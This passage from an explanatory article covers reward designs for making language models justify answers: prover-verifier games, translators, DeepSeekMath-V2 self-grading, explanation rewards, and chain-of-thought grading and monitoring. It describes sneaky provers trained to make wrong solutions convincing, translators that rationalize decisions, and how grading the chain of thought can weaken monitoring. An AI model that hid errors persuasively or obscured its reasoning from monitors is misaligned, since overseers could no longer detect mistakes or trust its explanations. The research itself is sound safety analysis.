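With the first reward, the verifiers became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues attacked each one with newly trained provers that had only played the sneaky role. After the initial round, verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computing power resisted every attack of up to 8,000 steps. Those with a thousandth remained vulnerable to two of the three kinds of attack until round 4.

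The method needs the right gap in scale between the two models. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power was apparently too weak to check anything, and training became unstable. When the two models were the same size, the prover became accurate, but its solutions were hard to follow and the verifier did not become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it.

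### What people could check

To find out whether people also benefit, Kirchner and colleagues gave contractors 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct. They first tested a policy trained only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions later became largely unintelligible. As training went on, the contractors judged its solutions less accurately and more slowly, especially on problems it could not solve reliably.

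The helpful prover's solutions became easier to check from round to round. By the last round, the contractors did about as well with them as with solutions from the starting model, which had learned from human-written mathematics. The game therefore produced much more legible solutions than training on correctness did, but it didn't improve on the starting model. The contractors also got worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes over the rounds, although this result comes from the flawed pilot study too.

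The helpful prover was more accurate than the starting model but less accurate than the policy trained for correctness alone. This loss of accuracy from training for legibility is called the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports accuracies of 60% for the prover and 80% for the policy trained for correctness alone.

The legibility requirement may not explain the whole difference. The helpful prover became less accurate towards the end of each round, possibly because it shared parameters with the sneaky prover. The prover also could not work through a problem privately, because its chain of thought was the solution that the verifier read. Kirchner and colleagues add that they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the policy was less accurate but easier to follow.

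### Translating a finished solution

Kim and Lee avoid the tax by separating solving from explaining. They train a solver only for correctness, then freeze it. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's solution so that a weak verifier can check it, keeping the same final answer. A sneaky translator is given the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one. The verifier trains against both translators, as in the original game.

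The solver and the translators used Llama-2-7B, and the verifier used a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The table shows accuracy on 1,024 arithmetic problems.

| Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6 |
| Solver | 57.0 |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9 |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3 |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so their accuracy was bound to be nearly the same. It matters more whether the translations are easier to check. Kim and Lee report that the translations became shorter and more structured, but they did not test them on people. They also acknowledge that the ordinary game may have done badly because its prover had no chain of thought before its proof, whereas the translator starts from worked-out reasoning.

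The translator has a harder job when the solver is wrong, which happens 43% of the time. It must then keep the wrong answer, and the reward is meant to discourage it from making that answer convincing. Kim and Lee standardize the verifier's scores within a group of four translations. If v is the result, a translation with the solver's answer earns

$$R = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } v > 0 \text{ and the solver is right} \\ -v & \text{if } v > 0 \text{ and the solver is wrong} \\ -2 & \text{if } v \le 0 \end{cases}$$

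In a group of four, v cannot exceed 1.73. The most convincing translation of a wrong solution therefore earns at least −1.73, which is higher than the −2 for a translation that is less convincing than average. A translation that is barely more convincing than average earns the most. The reward discourages the most persuasive defence of a wrong answer, but it also punishes a translation that makes the error obvious.

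In this game, the translator counts as faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, even if it replaces the solver's argument with a different one. That is acceptable in arithmetic, where a proof's validity doesn't depend on how anyone found the answer. But on the question of what the nurse should do about a colleague's mistake, the same training could teach the translator to supply respectable reasons for whatever the solver had decided. The verifier would also lack the known answers it learns from in arithmetic.

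### Proofs with a self-assessment

A policy can also justify its work by stating where it may be wrong. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) combined this with a reward for complete proofs. Mathematicians first graded a sample of model-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). A verifier then learned to list the faults in a proof and predict its grade, without seeing a reference solution.

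A verifier rewarded only for its predicted grade could give a bad proof the correct low grade while citing faults that did not exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a meta-verifier, which checks whether the faults are real and whether they justify the grade. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so an accurate grade with invented reasons earned little. The average quality score of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its grades stayed equally accurate. The meta-verifier produced those quality scores and also helped determine the reward, so the improvement may partly reflect the meta-verifier's biases.

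The proof-writing policy had a similar problem. When it wrote and assessed a proof in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found faults. Shao and colleagues gave it the reward

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\big(1 - |s' - s|\big)\,m$$

where s is the verifier's grade for the proof, s′ is the policy's own grade, and m is the meta-verification score for the policy's analysis. A response in the wrong format earns nothing. The table shows the reward when an honest analysis gets full marks for m.

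| Verifier's grade | Policy's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | At most 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The policy always gets a higher reward for admitting a fault than for denying it, but it gets little reward for a hopeless proof even if it admits the faults. It gets the most reward by finding and correcting its mistakes before it submits the proof.

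The final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Human experts graded these proofs. The results required a lot of computing power because the model began with 64 proofs per problem, assessed each one 64 times, and refined the best for up to 16 rounds.

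On other hard problems, the proofs that the policy graded highest also received verifier scores well above its average. This suggests that the policy had learned to recognize good proofs, or at least proofs that its verifier scores highly. Shao and colleagues didn't compare it with a policy trained on proof grades alone, so the contribution of the self-assessment is unknown.

As the policy improved, experts needed more time to find its errors. In the last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues replaced the experts with repeated automatic checks. The program gave a proof a low grade only if several analyses assigned that grade and the meta-verifier confirmed the faults they cited. If no analysis found a genuine fault, the proof got a 1. Repeated checking works here because a single real gap invalidates a proof, and many checks are likely to find it. Advice about the blood thinner can't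 be tested this way, because it can be sound even though it carries a real risk of bleeding, no matter how many analyses mention that risk.

### Reasons that let a reader predict

A different kind of justification explains someone else's behaviour, and the reward can depend on how well the explanation predicts it. In Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, a 7-billion-parameter model predicts how people choose between gambles. One option might pay $27 for certain, and the other $25 with a probability of 90% or $92 with a probability of 10%. The model reasons about the choice and then predicts the share of people who pick each option. The main part of its reward is

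$$r = 1 - |\hat p - p|$$

where p is the actual share who chose the second option and p̂ is the prediction. If 71% chose it and the model predicted 60%, the reward is 0.89. Format points encourage the model to write its reasoning before the prediction, but nothing scores the content of that reasoning.

Zhu and colleagues trained a model with GRPO on about 13,000 gambles and tested it on 1,462 others. Its mean squared error fell from 0.0694 to 0.0148. Supervised training on the percentages alone, with no reasoning, reached 0.0144, which was not significantly different. Requiring an explanation therefore took much more computing power without improving the predictions.

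To test whether the reasoning affected the predictions, they gave each model the other's reasoning. The table shows the resulting errors.

| Model making the prediction | With its own reasoning | With the other's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.0694 | 0.0212 |
| After training | 0.0148 | 0.0695 |

The error depended much more on the reasoning than on the model. This is good evidence that the trained model uses the text it writes, but the text may have contained the answer. Zhu and colleagues removed the formatted prediction at the end, but the reasoning itself often included a final prediction. The other model could have copied a percentage from there without using the explanation.

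Zhu and colleagues also replaced the human choices with artificial ones, so they could compare the model's explanations with a known cause. When the artificial choosers always took the option with the higher average payoff, the model's reasoning came to focus on average payoffs. In a second dataset, the choices depended only on how many possible outcomes each option had. The reward climbed towards 0.97, so the model had learned the pattern. However, complexity, the real cause, rose only from about 16th to about 6th among the psychological mechanisms mentioned most often in its reasoning, behind several that had no effect on the choices. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the prompt, which still presented the task as predicting people's choices.

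Twenty volunteers, most of them researchers or graduate students, preferred the trained model's reasoning to the original's in 61.5% of comparisons. They judged which explanation seemed more reasonable, not whether it was true. With a weaker model of 2 billion parameters, the method also failed on accuracy, with an error of 0.0526 compared with 0.0162 for supervised training without reasoning. The weaker model's reasoning rarely compared average payoffs.

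*Translate Policy to Language* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) rewards a model for explanations that help a reader infer another system's decision, such as a move in the strategy game StarCraft II or an answer to a multiple-choice question. The explaining model sees the situation but not the decision, so it can't simply restate the decision. Three other language models read the situation and the explanation, and the reward depends on the probability they assign to the actual decision. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues' sufficiency reward applies a similar idea to a model's own answer.

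Each sentence's reward is the change it makes in the readers' estimated probability of the actual decision. If that probability goes from 0.25 to 0.40, then to 0.35, then to 0.80, the three sentences receive +0.15, −0.05 and +0.45. Because the readers' estimates are noisy, Yang and colleagues train another model to generate smoothed versions of them. The table shows how often GPT-4o, which was not used in the reward, inferred the decision from the explanation.

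| Training | StarCraft II (%) | Professional exams (%) | Mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating written explanations | 58.2 | 68.9 | 66.7 |
| Readers' estimates as the reward | 64.0 | 70.3 | 69.4 |
| Smoothed estimates as the reward | 76.4 | 77.2 | 80.4 |
| The same, with stated decisions masked | 74.3 | 75.4 | 76.8 |

Masking lowered the scores by only two to four points, so the explanations contained more than a stated guess. In a mathematics test, 45 participants inferred the decision from the explanations 89.2% of the time, compared with 63.5% for the strongest rival method. Yang and colleagues prove that smoothing can bring the reward closer to human judgements, but mainly when the errors behave like random noise. Smoothing would not remove a weakness that all the readers share, such as a liking for confident arguments.

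Even if a reader can infer a system's decision from an explanation, that doesn't show that the explanation gives the system's actual reason. In the exam questions that Yang and colleagues print, the decision is the correct answer, so a good explanation is a good solution. In StarCraft II, a plausible explanation about retreating from a stronger enemy could help a reader infer the system's move even if the system had responded to something else. A stricter reward would depend on whether the reader can predict several related decisions. If the model explains that the nurse's choice depended on the patient being unharmed, a reader should be able to predict what the model would recommend if the patient had been injured.

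### Better reasoning or better persuasion?

Requiring a model to justify its answers might improve the policy, because writing out reasons can expose mistakes. For example, explaining the dose of a blood thinner may reveal that the model ignored the patient's kidney function. DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs improved as it revised them in response to its own criticism, which fits this account. But the model made these revisions after training, with extra computing power, so they do not show that the reward for self-assessment improved its first attempts. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, which allow a direct comparison, requiring reasoning left accuracy unchanged in one model and greatly reduced it in a smaller one.

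The sneaky prover is strong evidence that a policy can learn to justify its answers without learning to get them right. The skill that makes a correct solution clear can also make a wrong one harder to detect. The sneaky prover has the same parameters as the helpful prover and differs only in its prompt and the reward for its role. Its early solutions contained several obvious mistakes, but later ones were mostly sound, with a flaw in one place, such as an equation that mistranslated the question.

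A separate danger is that a model may reach the right conclusion but rationalize it afterward with reasons that played no part in reaching it. The translator is designed to rationalize in this way. The model trained on the artificial gambling data was not, but it still predicted choices accurately while often citing causes that had not influenced them.

Kirchner and colleagues used similar models and problems throughout their experiments and varied little besides the requirement. Rewarding correctness made solutions accurate but hard to follow, and rewarding persuasiveness alone eventually made them wrong. The prover-verifier game kept solutions easy to follow but made them somewhat less accurate than rewarding correctness did. The comparison is imperfect because the runs stopped under different rules and only the game trained the model to deceive as well as to help. The experiments also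 covered only arithmetic.

For an open-ended task, a useful measure would be the gap between how often readers accept good answers and how often they accept bad ones. Suppose readers accept 80% of good answers and 30% of bad ones before training, and 95% and 70% afterwards. Acceptance has risen for both, but the gap has shrunk from 50 points to 25, so the justifications have become more persuasive but less useful for telling good answers from bad. Measuring this requires a set of answers that experts agree are bad, such as advice to alter the patient's chart, and the best case a model can make for each.

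### Should the reward see the chain of thought?

A designer who wants sound reasoning has good reason to score the chain of thought itself. A judge that sees only the final answer can't tell how the model reached it. ReCode's gated reasoning score also improved accuracy on programming problems.

The main objection to grading the chain of thought is that developers also use it to monitor their models. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI describes this monitoring as an effective but fragile way to detect misaligned behaviour, both during training and after release. It names direct grading as one of the clearest risks to this method. Grading can make the reasoning less informative about what the model is doing.

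OpenAI says in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that its practice is to hide the chain of thought from automated graders. However, graders accidentally had access to it during some of the training of OpenAI's recent models. OpenAI examined whether this had made the models harder to monitor, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with its analysis. OpenAI kept its policy and said it was improving the internal processes meant to prevent such accidents.

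GRPO still trains the chain of thought even when the grader can't see it, because the algorithm reinforces whatever thinking preceded a high-scoring answer. But hidden thinking affects the reward only through the answer, so the policy gains nothing by making that thinking look good.

A common compromise is to score only the justification, as DeepSeek-AI did with its reward for helpfulness. Kirchner and colleagues likewise suggest letting one model reason freely and training another to write the explanation. For the nurse's dilemma, a judge could apply the whole rubric to the written reasons without seeing how the model arrived at them. Many of the reasoning-quality rewards described earlier could also score the justification instead of the reasoning.

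With this compromise, the judge cannot detect when the two texts disagree. Developers can check for disagreements in a sample of rollouts without using the result as a reward. But if they repeatedly discard training runs that fail this check, they still select for models whose chains of thought pass it, though much less strongly than if they used it to reward every rollout.
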